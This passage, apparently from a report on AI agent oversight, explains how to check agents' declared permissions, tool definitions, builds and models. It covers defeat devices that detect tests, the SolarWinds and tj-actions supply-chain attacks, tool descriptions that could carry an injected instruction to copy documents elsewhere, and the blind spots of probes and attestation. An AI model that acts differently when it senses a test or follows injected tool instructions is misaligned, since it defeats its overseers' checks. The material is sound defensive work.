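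The remaining quarter involved undisclosed side effects, including changing file permissions, filling a disk with leftover files and sending data elsewhere. One tool was described as converting a "local" PDF file, but its code uploaded the file to an outside company. An accounting firm that used it on client documents would have unknowingly disclosed them to that company.

The researchers checked by hand 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Eight of the flags were wrong, and five of the passed tools had a mismatch. They report that DCIChecker finds 97% of mismatches, or 192 of 197. But they sampled equal numbers from each group, while in the full dataset DCIChecker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. Scaling up the error rates gives about 1,830 correct flags and 380 missed mismatches. On those figures, DCIChecker found about 83% of mismatches,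 and the true mismatch rate among tools with a description is nearer 13% than 11.2%. Both estimates are rough because they depend on only five observed misses.

Conventional security scanners are a poor substitute. Agent Scan, a scanner built for agents, found 50 of the same 197 mismatches. The comparison favours DCIChecker because the researchers drew the sample from its results. But Agent Scan was also looking for different problems, and a tool that skips a promised approval may contain no conventional security flaw.

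### The Volkswagen case

The best-known false declaration about software concerned cars. To sell a new model in the United States, a carmaker needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The application had to include emissions test results, along with a detailed description of each "auxiliary emission control device" and a justification for it. This meant any part of the design that adjusted the emission controls in response to something it sensed, such as speed or temperature. In effect, the application included a manifest of the rules by which the car controlled its pollution.

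Volkswagen's applications for emissions certificates omitted software that detected the official test and weakened the emission controls at other times. In its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that employees had deceived US regulators from about 2006. Each application came with a signed statement that, to the best of the company's knowledge, the cars' emission controls would not create unreasonable risks to public health. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board relied on what the company told them when they issued the certificates.

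The official test couldn't expose the omission. A technician ran the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and followed a published pattern of speeds. Accurate measurements from this test could still be a poor guide to the car's emissions on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University instead measured emissions on ordinary roads, using portable equipment in the cars. Two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, although they had met the limit on a dynamometer. The road tests showed this discrepancy but couldn't show what caused it. The concerns emerged in mid-2014, according to Cars.com's timeline *VW Diesel Crisis*. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions before regulators set out their accusations in letters of 18 September 2015.

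Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over a scheme involving about 590,000 US vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), found the cause by analysing the software in the engine's control unit. When the engine started under ordinary conditions, the software treated the car as under test by default. It then compared the distance covered over time with the patterns of known official tests. Once the car's driving no longer matched any of them, the software switched to settings that let the car emit up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Later versions also monitored the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a dynamometer.

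The technical documentation included this logic under the name "customer-specific acoustic condition". An inspector reading a list of components would probably have taken it for noise control. A manifest can mislead even when it lists every part, if the names don't make clear what the parts do.

Bosch made the control unit, and the researchers found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of its code. The carmakers set numerical values that adapted the code to each vehicle. An automated search of 926 copies of the software found a potential defeat device in 406. At least one test pattern was active in 333 of these, according to jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017), which relays the paper's results. The other 73 contained the code but had no active pattern. A regulator would have needed the values as well as the code to tell the two groups apart, just as an auditor of an agent needs its remote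 settings.

The search could detect only the kind of logic that Volkswagen used. Contag and colleagues examined a Fiat 500X by hand and found different logic in its software, which had two sets of rules for clearing a device that traps nitrogen oxides. One set was labelled for official approval and the other for "real driving". The approval rules stopped applying 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about the length of a standard test.

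When the paper appeared, Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test and had not acknowledged a defeat device. The researchers got the Fiat software from a car-tuning site, so they couldn't be certain it was authentic, but their main findings agreed with tests by Germany's vehicle authority.

### Testing a manifest

A checker can read the code, compare the declared permissions with the ones the system uses, or measure how the system behaves in conditions its makers didn't expect anyone to test.

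Reading the code can expose behaviour that would almost never occur in a test. It would reveal the missing approval step in the order tool without anybody placing an order. But the reader needs all the relevant code, and much of it may be elsewhere. At the deepest level that DCIChecker examined, 43% of the calls led to outside libraries, which it didn't follow. Values that the harness fetches from a server aren't in the code either. The model is harder to check, because nobody can read its parameters and predict how it will respond to a particular letter. The supplier may also run different code from the copy it handed over, a problem that signing and attestation address.

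Comparing permissions takes less work and is easier to automate. Researchers have long done this with Android apps by checking the permissions an app requests against the functions its code uses. The accounting firm could compare its manifest with a month of logs and network records. The manifest is false if the agent opened a folder outside the declared list. If the agent was allowed to email anyone but wrote only to one client, the manifest is accurate but the permission is too broad.

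This comparison would catch the "local" PDF converter if its declared permissions excluded network access. It would miss the order tool, which needs the same permission to submit an order whether or not anyone approved it. It would also miss the false weather tool, since forecasts and exchange rates both require a network connection. A month of records may also omit a permission the agent uses once a year.

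Testing behaviour works even when the supplier keeps its code secret. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in a car's emission controls through vehicle tests alone, and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz cars. The checker should vary whatever the official test holds constant. In the early 1990s, for instance, General Motors sold Cadillacs that exceeded carbon monoxide limits when the air conditioning was on, but the official test was run with it off. The company had changed the fuel mixture to fix a stalling problem, so a gap between test and road emissions doesn't always mean the maker planned to cheat.

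To test the office agent, a checker could copy the firm's setup and give the agent realistic work, with invented clients and no sign that it was a test. The checker could ask it to email an undeclared address and place a misleading instruction in a client's letter, then watch the mail gateway and network connections. As with the March claim, one unapproved email would contradict the manifest, but a hundred approved ones wouldn't prove it true, because the approval step might still fail at a time of day, with a type of attachment or under a remote setting that the checker never tried.

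## Tying the manifest to the system that is running

Results from testing the office agent in a copy of the firm's setup apply to the agent that handles clients' files only if both run the same software with the same instructions. A version label such as "office-agent/3.3" isn't enough to show that they do. The firm also needs to check that the software its working server loads matches the manifest Osei approved.

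### From an approved list to a loaded program

Suppose a supplier writes the harness and the mail tool, and the firm installs them on its own server. Linking them to the manifest takes five steps:

1. The supplier computes a hash of each component, such as the harness and the mail tool's code. The firm does the same for its system prompt and tool definitions, and puts all the hashes in the manifest.
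2. Osei signs the manifest, so one signature covers every hash in it.
3. The supplier's build system, which turns source code into an installable program, also produces a signed record of the source code it used and the process it followed.
4. Before installing a component, the firm's installer checks the signatures, compares the component's hash with the manifest, and compares the build record with what the firm expects.
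5. Whenever the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. A security chip stores the result and signs it on request.

Version 3.3 of the firm's manifest isn't ready to be tied to the running system. It has a hash for the mail tool's code, c05d...b8, but no entry for the harness or the operating system. Someone could replace the harness, and remove the approval step with it, without changing any hash in the manifest.

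The installer should refuse to install the mail tool if it computes a hash other than c05d...b8. Even if the hashes match, the tool Osei approved may contain parts that the supplier's developers didn't write.

### The SolarWinds compromise

In 2020, intruders used an update from SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, to reach the company's customers. They had broken into the build system and installed a program that inserted malicious code during each build, so a developer who reviewed the source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the update like any other release. SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments* points out that the update passed every signature check because the signature was valid.

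Hashing wouldn't have helped the customers either. Their manifests would have recorded the malicious update's hash, and every later comparison would have matched. The customers had good evidence that SolarWinds had released the file, but none about how the company had built it from source code.

### Build provenance

A record of that process is called build provenance. It identifies who built a package, by what process and from which source code. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is an open specification that grades how far a customer can rely on such a record. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above zero:

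| Level | What the producer does | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies provenance, which may be incomplete or unsigned | The package matches its stated origin, if nobody forged the record. This mainly catches mistakes, such as a build from the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | Builds on a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance | Nobody altered the package after the build |
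| 3 | Uses a platform that also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | There is strong evidence that nobody interfered during the build either |

The SolarWinds intruders interfered during the build, so a customer would have needed SLSA level 3. But SLSA's *Supply chain threats* describes the higher levels only as making it harder for an attacker to forge provenance and stay in the build system. An intruder who fully controls the platform that signs the records can sign false ones.

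Provenance is also of little use to a customer who doesn't know what it should contain. In another case on SLSA's list, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users of Codecov, a software-testing service, downloaded its program. Provenance would have shown that the file hadn't been built from the expected source code by the expected build process. But a customer's installer could check for this only if the expected source and build process had been recorded in advance. The accounting firm could add both to its manifest next to each hash.

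Provenance can be entirely accurate even when the source already contains malicious code. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the source code made a change that redirected currency to themself. SLSA suggests that a second reviewer could have caught it. Version 1.2 of the specification, released in November 2025, added a "Source Track" that covers this earlier stage (SLSA, 2025). According to SLSA's *What's new*, the track's second level concerns the history of the code, and its third requires continuous enforcement of technical controls on changes. SLSA does not protect against a dishonest producer of closed-source software.

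SLSA specifies what evidence a producer should supply, and in-toto provides a common format for it. The format can describe any aspect of how software was produced, so a supplier could use it for test results as well as builds. The project calls its records "attestations", but they describe how software was made, not what a machine has loaded. in-toto began as university research and is now well established. It published version 1.0 of its specification in June 2023 and graduated from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's programme for maturing open-source projects in April 2025 (CNCF, 2025).

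SolarWinds has adopted in-toto, according to NYU's *CNCF announces graduation of in-toto security framework, enhancing software supply chain integrity*. SolarWinds reported that it met many of the requirements for the top level of an older, four-level SLSA scale, but that it still had gaps and its progress varied by product. A customer should therefore ask for the provenance of the specific product it is buying.

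### Rebuilding the program elsewhere

Customers can avoid relying on a single build system if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code, tools and instructions always produce an identical file. An independent party repeats the build on its own machine and compares hashes. If the hashes match, the released file corresponds to the source code, unless the same hidden fault affected both machines.

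Rebuilding the SolarWinds update from source and comparing hashes would have been the most direct check on it. A clean machine wouldn't have inserted the malicious code, so its file would have had a different hash from the one SolarWinds shipped. But SolarWinds sells closed-source software, and outsiders can't rebuild a program without its source. The company would have had to run a second, separate build system or give the code to someone its customers trusted.

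Many programs would fail the comparison for harmless reasons. For example, a build tool may write the current time into the file or process source files in an unpredictable order. Developers have to remove such differences before a mismatch means much.

Independent rebuilding is already used for open-source software. A review by CNCF describes rebuilderd, a program that coordinates rebuilds as part of the Reproducible Builds project and can publish its results in in-toto's format. SLSA accepts a later reproducible build as one basis for trustworthy provenance at level 2 but doesn't require one. The accounting firm could ask for rebuilds of its harness and mail tool, but not realistically of its language model, because training a large model again would be very expensive and would rarely produce identical weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

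### Public logs of signatures

A thief with a developer's credentials can sign a malicious program in the developer's name, and the developer may never find out. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, addresses this by recording signatures in Rekor, a public log built so that nobody can remove an entry without being detected. Developers can sign with an existing online identity instead of guarding a private key for years.

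A successful check shows that the signature is valid for the stated identity and that the signing is publicly logged. The owner of that identity can then search the log for signatures they didn't make. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a monitor that alerts package maintainers to new signings. This protection works only if someone monitors the log. It wouldn't have exposed the SolarWinds update, because the company signed that update itself and the log entry would have looked like an ordinary release.

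PyPI and npm, the main public Python and JavaScript package collections, both support Sigstore-signed build records. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced the general release of a redesigned log that is cheaper to run. The monitoring tools were less mature, and in December 2025 Trail of Bits was still preparing its monitor for production use. Sigstore aims to keep its public Rekor server available 99.5% of the time, which allows nearly 44 hours of outage a year. A firm whose installer looks up entries online should decide beforehand whether an outage blocks installation.

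### Signing model weights

A user can't tell by inspecting a model's weights whether someone has tampered with them, which Google (2025) gives as a reason for signing them. Some model files also contain executable code. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, adds that the team that trains a model usually isn't the team that deploys it, so several teams may handle the files.

OpenSSF's Model Signing format applies the first two steps of the firm's procedure to the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest with each file's path and hash. The signer then signs that manifest. The signature covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. If an attacker replaced only the tokenizer, the check would fail. A compressed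 version of the model has different files, so it needs its own signature.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user verifies a model by supplying the files, the signature and the expected signer's identity. A successful check shows that the files are exactly the ones this signer signed, but a model would also pass if its own trainers had taught it to behave badly.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release of version 1.0 of the signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA uses the format for its model releases. The listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labeled the package "alpha" in October 2025, so a firm should expect changes.

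None of this helps the accounting firm if it uses its model over the internet, because the weights stay on the supplier's computers and the firm has nothing to hash. The supplier could publish a signed model and answer the firm's requests with a cheaper one. Sharif cites this kind of silent substitution in a separate individual Internet-Draft, which proposes that suppliers attest to the model they have deployed and sign each output with details of the model that produced it. The firm could hold the supplier to these signed statements, but it would need evidence from the supplier's machines to confirm them.

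### Measuring a machine as it starts

The installer checks a file when the firm installs it, but an administrator could replace the harness a week later. Attestation addresses this by having the machine produce signed evidence of the software it has loaded.

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *RFC 9683*, describe the procedure for network equipment such as routers, and servers can use the same method. The machine needs a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a private key that never leaves it. The chip also has registers, small stores for hashes. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only submit a measurement, which is the hash of a component, and the chip then updates the register by a fixed rule:

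`new value = H(old value || measurement)`

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the chip joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing them.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose H treats the joined digits as one number and returns the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The firmware, which is the first software to run, has the measurement 41, the operating system has 17 and the harness has 85. The chip joins 00 and 41 to make 0041, which leaves a remainder of 41. It then joins 41 and 17 to make 4117, which leaves 43. Finally, it joins 43 and 85 to make 4385, which leaves 20.

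| Start-up | Measurements, in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| As approved | 41, 17, 85 | 41, 43, 20 |
| With an altered operating system | 41, 52, 85 | 41, 78, 28 |
| With the harness before the operating system | 41, 85, 17 | 41, 14, 59 |

The altered machine finishes at 28 even though its firmware and harness are approved. The reordered machine finishes at 59 even though all three of its components are approved. With this toy function, a cheat could bring the altered machine back to 20 by also changing the harness to one with the measurement 77. With a sound hash function, nobody can find such a component in practice. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that, for the same reason, software can't remove a measurement from the register once it is there.

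Each stage of startup measures the next one before launching it, so the hash of a malicious operating system is in the register before that system can run and interfere. The specification for PCs also forbids resetting the chip without restarting the machine. Otherwise, the malicious system could reset the chip to clear the register and then submit the approved measurements.

A separate computer, the verifier, then checks the result. It sends the machine a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with the register's value, so nobody can pass off an old answer as new. The machine also sends a list of the individual measurements. The verifier applies the rule to the list, checks that the result matches the signed value, and then compares each measurement with the approved one. Without the list, a final value of 28 would show that something had changed, but not that it was the operating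 system.

A successful check establishes that a particular machine started with particular software in a particular order. Other systems can act on this result. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, which defines the general roles in attestation, gives the example of a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a machine in an unknown state. The accounting firm's file server could likewise withhold client files until the agent's server had passed. The firm should also save the signed value in the log for each run, so a later auditor can check which software was on the machine that wrote the log.

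The technique is mature. *RFC 9683*, published in December 2024, is guidance rather than a binding standard. Apple offers companies a similar service for the devices they manage, using hashes that each device computes at start-up and stores in hardware registers.

### A service that publishes its measurements

Customers can verify a remote service this way only if they know which measurements to expect. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, announced in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes these measurements for all the code that runs on its servers in a public append-only log. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains attestations from the servers and compares them with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.

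Apple could still release bad software under this arrangement, but it would first have to list that software publicly, where outsiders can examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools Apple provides for checking the log, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. The company offers up to $100,000 to anyone who runs unattested code on the service.

Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of adding its measurements to the log, or once relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. A device could therefore send data to a correctly listed release before any outside researcher had seen it.

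Researchers who inspect the software can also miss faults or find them late. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, August 2026) reported a serious flaw in the service, which shows that attested software can still be insecure.

Unlike with an accountable office agent, nobody can later reconstruct what the service did with a request. To protect privacy, Apple deletes the user's data after each response and omits general-purpose logging. A user can have strong evidence of which software handled a request, but the accounting firm's clients would also want evidence of what the software did with it, so the firm couldn't simply copy Apple's design.

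In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the service's extension to Google's data centres, using Intel and NVIDIA processors and a Google security chip. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview that summer.

### What start-up measurements leave out

Each measurement relies on software that ran earlier, so no earlier software can measure the first piece of code. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) describes this starting point as "implicitly trusted". If the first code is malicious, it can submit the approved hash for whatever it launches, and every later check will pass.

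The verifier also has to trust that the hardware's private key hasn't been stolen. Researchers with physical access to servers have recently extracted these keys from some current processors, and anyone who has a key can sign false measurements. Apple's expanded service reduces this risk by keeping a ledger of all the hardware in use. For components that could leak user data, it also requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to forge the attestation.

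Software can also change after start-up. Linux can measure each program as it launches, but Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of a running system's memory to future work. If an intruder altered the harness in memory at noon, that morning's measurement wouldn't reveal it. Restarting the server before each important batch of work would shorten the time since the last measurement. Agents also load tools and skills during a run, and the harness has to check those itself, for instance by accepting a tool definition only if its hash matches the approved one.

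Designers choose which settings to measure. systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems, measures its own configuration file and the options it gives the operating system. The accounting firm could have the server measure the system prompt before launching the harness, and compare the result with 7be1...c4 in the manifest. This check wouldn't work for next week's letters, because they have no approved hash. coreboot's *Measured Boot* describes a related problem with data that changes with outside input. The start-up software puts that data in a separate register so that the other values stay predictable.

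Settings that a supplier can change remotely are easy to overlook. Apple's security guide has an appendix on services that accept new configuration while running, according to the contents list that ConductAtlas captured. An auditor would need to find out which such settings the attestation covers. In the accounting firm's case, a server could pass every check at start-up and then fetch a setting that replaces the model.

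Finally, the approved measurements usually come from the manufacturer. If Volkswagen's cars had supported attestation, it could have confirmed that each car was running exactly the engine software the company had released, including the defeat device. The order tool whose code skipped the promised approval would also pass. Attestation can show that the program a checker tested is the one that started on the server, but the checker still has to find out what that program does.

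## Controlling updates and detecting silent changes

A system keeps changing after it has been checked, because suppliers fix faults, replace models and add features to tools. A firm that refused every update would soon be running software with known security holes, so the accounting firm needs a way to review the changes it hears about and detect any others.

### What counts as a silent change

For the accounting firm, a change is silent if nobody tells Osei about it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a "silent update" slightly differently, as a change that materially affects users without public disclosure. If a supplier announced a new model only by email to its customers, that would be a silent update by this definition, even though the firm would know about it. A new permission that the agent hasn't used yet wouldn't count, because it hasn't affected users, but Osei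 would still want to approve it.

They sort changes by where in the system they occur. In the table, "API" means the interface through which other software uses a model.

| Layer | Examples | Would the firm's own hashes reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training, or storing the weights at lower precision to save money | No, because the weights are on the supplier's computers |
| System | New system prompts, safety filters, tools, or rules for routing requests between models | Only for the parts the firm runs itself |
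| Surface | A chatbot and an API that behave differently under one model name, or a switch of model during a conversation | No |

Abraham and Bucknall point out that current regulation mostly concerns the model, although many changes happen in the system around it.

A supplier can also change its service without knowing it. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found the cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. A contract requiring suppliers to announce changes wouldn't have helped these customers.

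### Tracing a model to its safety evaluation

A firm choosing a model may rely on the supplier's published safety tests. These are relevant only if the model that answers the firm's requests is the one the supplier tested. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders could confirm that the two models were the same for nine suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Seven of the nine suppliers published numerical safety results, and all nine had versioned model names. But only Anthropic identified the tested model by a fixed version that customers could also request, and some of its reported results were the highest scores across several internal versions. No supplier gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the safety report.

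OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the company's API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Even if it did, a customer couldn't verify that the API runs that version, because the model name in an API response is only the supplier's statement and the customer can't inspect the weights, instructions and filters behind it.

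One researcher did the scoring and the other audited the evidence. They used only public documents and ordinary API access, so they would have missed any additional information that suppliers give large customers in private.

Suppliers intend some model names to refer to different models over time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Five of the nine suppliers documented how to request a fixed version instead, and the accounting firm should request one where it can. The supplier can still change a safety filter without changing the version name.

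The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can note the hash and later request the same version. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that suppliers could link evaluations to deployed models if they chose to. Without attestation, customers must still trust Replicate to run the version it lists.

### The tj-actions attack

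Version labels can be just as unreliable for software that a firm downloads. In March 2025, an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a small component that more than 23,000 projects on GitHub used in their automated builds. Most of them requested it by a version label such as "v45", and whoever controls a component on GitHub can move its labels to different code.

The attacker moved most of the component's labels, including those of old releases, to the same malicious code. A project could then request a version it had used safely for months and receive the attacker's program instead. The program copied passwords and access keys from the build machine into the build log, which anyone could read if the project was public.

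Moving a label doesn't change a hash, so projects that had pinned the component to a hash of the approved code were protected unless they updated the pin to the malicious code during the attack. StepSecurity, a security company, discovered the problem when its monitoring showed builds connecting to an unexpected internet address.

### How often tools change under the same name

AI agents' tools also change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the whole public MCP registry, a directory from which people install tool servers. In August 2026 the registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. About 51% of these had changed their description, software packages or internet address between versions, and 40.6% had made at least one change that altered the server's meaning or destination while every identifier stayed the same.

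Many of the changes behind the 40.6% may be harmless. Nine in ten of these servers had edited their descriptions, and Kraishan counted any rewording, which could include corrected typos. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different host are more worrying. If the accounting firm used one of them, its clients' documents would start going to a different computer, possibly another company's. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can tell a routine move from a takeover.

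The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the census couldn't detect a changed input format or a reworded tool description. It also couldn't detect changes in what the tools do.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, looked for changes in tools' behaviour by calling them. They installed fixed versions of 16 public servers, sent harmless requests to 59 of their tools and recorded the answers. They repeated the same requests eleven times over the next eleven weeks. Some tools' answers vary from one call to the next, so the researchers counted a change only if it exceeded the tool's initial variation.

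Seven of the 59 tools changed, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same. None of the changes looked malicious:

- Three weather tools gave new answers because the weather had changed.
- Three tools gave different error messages after the researchers reinstalled their servers. The server versions were the same, but they relied on a library for which the developers had specified a range of acceptable versions, and the installer chose one from that range.
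- A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted gradually. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different), it moved from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 by day 55. The researchers attribute this to the online service that the tool queries.

The firm could have prevented the changes to the error messages by pinning the library as well as the server, but pinning software on its own computer would not have stopped the documentation tool from changing.

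### What repeated probes can miss

The firm could run the same kind of test on its own tools, but it would detect only changes that affect the probes. If a tool now answers differently on a share *p* of all possible requests, the chance that *n* randomly chosen probes reveal the change is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If a change affects one request in twenty, eight probes have a 34% chance of revealing it and 64 probes have a 96% chance. If none of the available probes can trigger the change, running more of them won't reveal it.

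Chen and colleagues saw this in a trial with an AI agent. They replaced tools on four servers with versions that sometimes returned wrong values, then gave the agent 16 tasks. Without checks, wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks. With up to 512 probes per tool, wrong values still reached it in 9. All the remaining errors came from two tools. One of them performed calculations on stored data, but the probes referred to data that nobody had stored, so the genuine and altered versions both reported that it didn't exist. The benchmark scored every task as a success.

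Probing also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while sending a copy of the data elsewhere. Because a probe runs the tool, the accounting firm would have to test its mail tool in a separate copy of the system to avoid emailing clients.

### How a compatible update can widen an agent's powers

Other changes are visible in a tool's definition, but developers and overseers may judge them differently. Developers call an update backward compatible if every request that worked before still works. This protects programs that already use the tool. An overseer also needs to know whether the tool now accepts something it previously refused:

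`compatible: every call allowed before is still allowed`

`no wider: every value allowed now was already allowed before`

An update can pass the first test and fail the second. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real example from Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected anything else. Version 0.1.35 also accepted a "shell" argument, which could contain any text.

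A shell is a program that interprets commands, and the same command can do different things in different shells. A user might have approved the tool with a list of permitted commands written for one shell. After the update, the agent could choose a different shell, so the list no longer determined what could run. Old requests all still worked, so a developer checking compatibility would have found no problem.

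The accounting firm could have the same problem if an update to its mail tool added an optional "bcc" field. Emails without that field would still go through, but a check that looked only at the "to" field would approve a message to the client even if the agent had blind-copied it to someone else.

### Which changes should need a new approval

Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval again only when a new input format might allow something that the old one didn't. By default, their rule treats every argument as potentially important, so a developer can't avoid the check by giving a risky argument a harmless name. If the checking software can't determine whether the new format allows more, it requests approval.

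They compared this rule with three simpler ones on 565 pairs of successive releases, drawn from 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers between January 2025 and September 2026. The table gives the number of approval requests for tools that appeared in both releases of a pair.

| Rule | When it asks for approval | Requests | What it misses in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin everything | Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | Nothing |
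| Pin the input format | The input format changes | 1,197 | Reworded descriptions |
| SchemaCaps | The input format may have become wider | 645 | Reworded descriptions, and format changes that only narrow what the tool accepts |
| Compatibility | Old requests may no longer work | 617 | Reworded descriptions, and 412 changes that made the format wider |

All four rules would also ask about the 907 tools that were new in a release.

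SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule produced similar numbers of approval requests, but for different changes. Of the 1,197 changes to input formats, 580 left every old request valid. The compatibility rule accepted all 580 automatically, including the 412 that widened a format. SchemaCaps would have required approval for all 412, while accepting hundreds of changes that only narrowed a format.

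Most of the 412 were probably harmless, such as a new setting for the number of results per page. The researchers checked by hand and found at least 76 that added or widened an argument affecting what the tool acted on, where it sent data or how it ran. These were concentrated in a few servers, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such changes are elsewhere.

Pinning everything is the safest of the four rules, but 807 of its 2,004 approval requests concerned only descriptions or titles, and that many requests make careless approval more likely. Ignoring descriptions is also risky, because the model reads them. A developer could add an instruction to send a copy of every document to another address, and the other three rules wouldn't detect the change if the input format stayed the same. A firm with hundreds of tools could use SchemaCaps for input formats and have someone review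 changed descriptions separately. The accounting firm has only two tools, so it can pin everything.

None of the rules detects a change in a tool's behaviour if its definition stays the same, and all of them missed such a change in a staged test. If the tool runs on the firm's own server, the firm can compare a hash of the code as well as the definition. For a remote tool, it has to rely on probes or on evidence from the supplier.

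Software in use in September 2026 checked less than any of these rules require. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products that connect to MCP tools or scan them. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those required new approval when a tool's input format became wider. VS Code, a widely used code editor, tied approval to the tool's name, so the approval stayed valid after the change.

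*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that developers sign each version of a tool definition. The user's software would store a hash of the approved definition and ask for approval again if the version number changed, or if the content changed under the same number. The definition could also include a hash of the technical specification of the tool's underlying service. This hash would reveal changes to the specification, but not changes in the service's behaviour that left the specification the same.

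### Detecting model changes from outside

The accounting firm can't hash a model on a supplier's computers, but it can compare the model's answers over time. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking one. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean the token is less likely.

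Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these values to detect changes. Their program sends the model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities. It repeats this many times, because the values fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed. It then averages the values for each token over two periods and calculates how far apart the averages are. An invented example with two tokens:

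| Period | Token A | Token B | Average difference from first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.40 | −1.50 | – |
| Second, no change | −0.42 | −1.46 | (0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.03 |
| Second, after a change | −1.90 | −0.40 | (1.50 + 1.10) / 2 = 1.30 |

After the change, the probability of token A fell from about 67% to 15%. The program checks whether a difference could be due to chance by mixing the answers from both periods and repeatedly dividing them at random into two groups. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real periods did, the model has probably changed.

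In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares longer answers.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (particular models offered by particular suppliers) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

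They had no way to confirm these changes. They had asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software that affects the answers. It also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, provided them.

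### False alarms and cheaper tests

The more often a test runs, the more false alarms it produces. A test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time would, if run every hour, produce about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter threshold when monitoring real suppliers. They reported a change only if the difference was greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

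A stricter threshold misses more small changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a standard problem in statistical monitoring, where the aim is to limit false alarms while detecting real changes as quickly as possible. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that accumulates evidence from a fixed set of prompts, using statistics designed for repeated checking.

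B3IT, a newer method (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for most likely reply. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same reply every time, but on these prompts it alternates. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the model then keeps giving the same reply. To find suitable prompts, B3IT sends many short ones three times each and keeps those that produce different replies. This worked on roughly three quarters of 131 endpoints.

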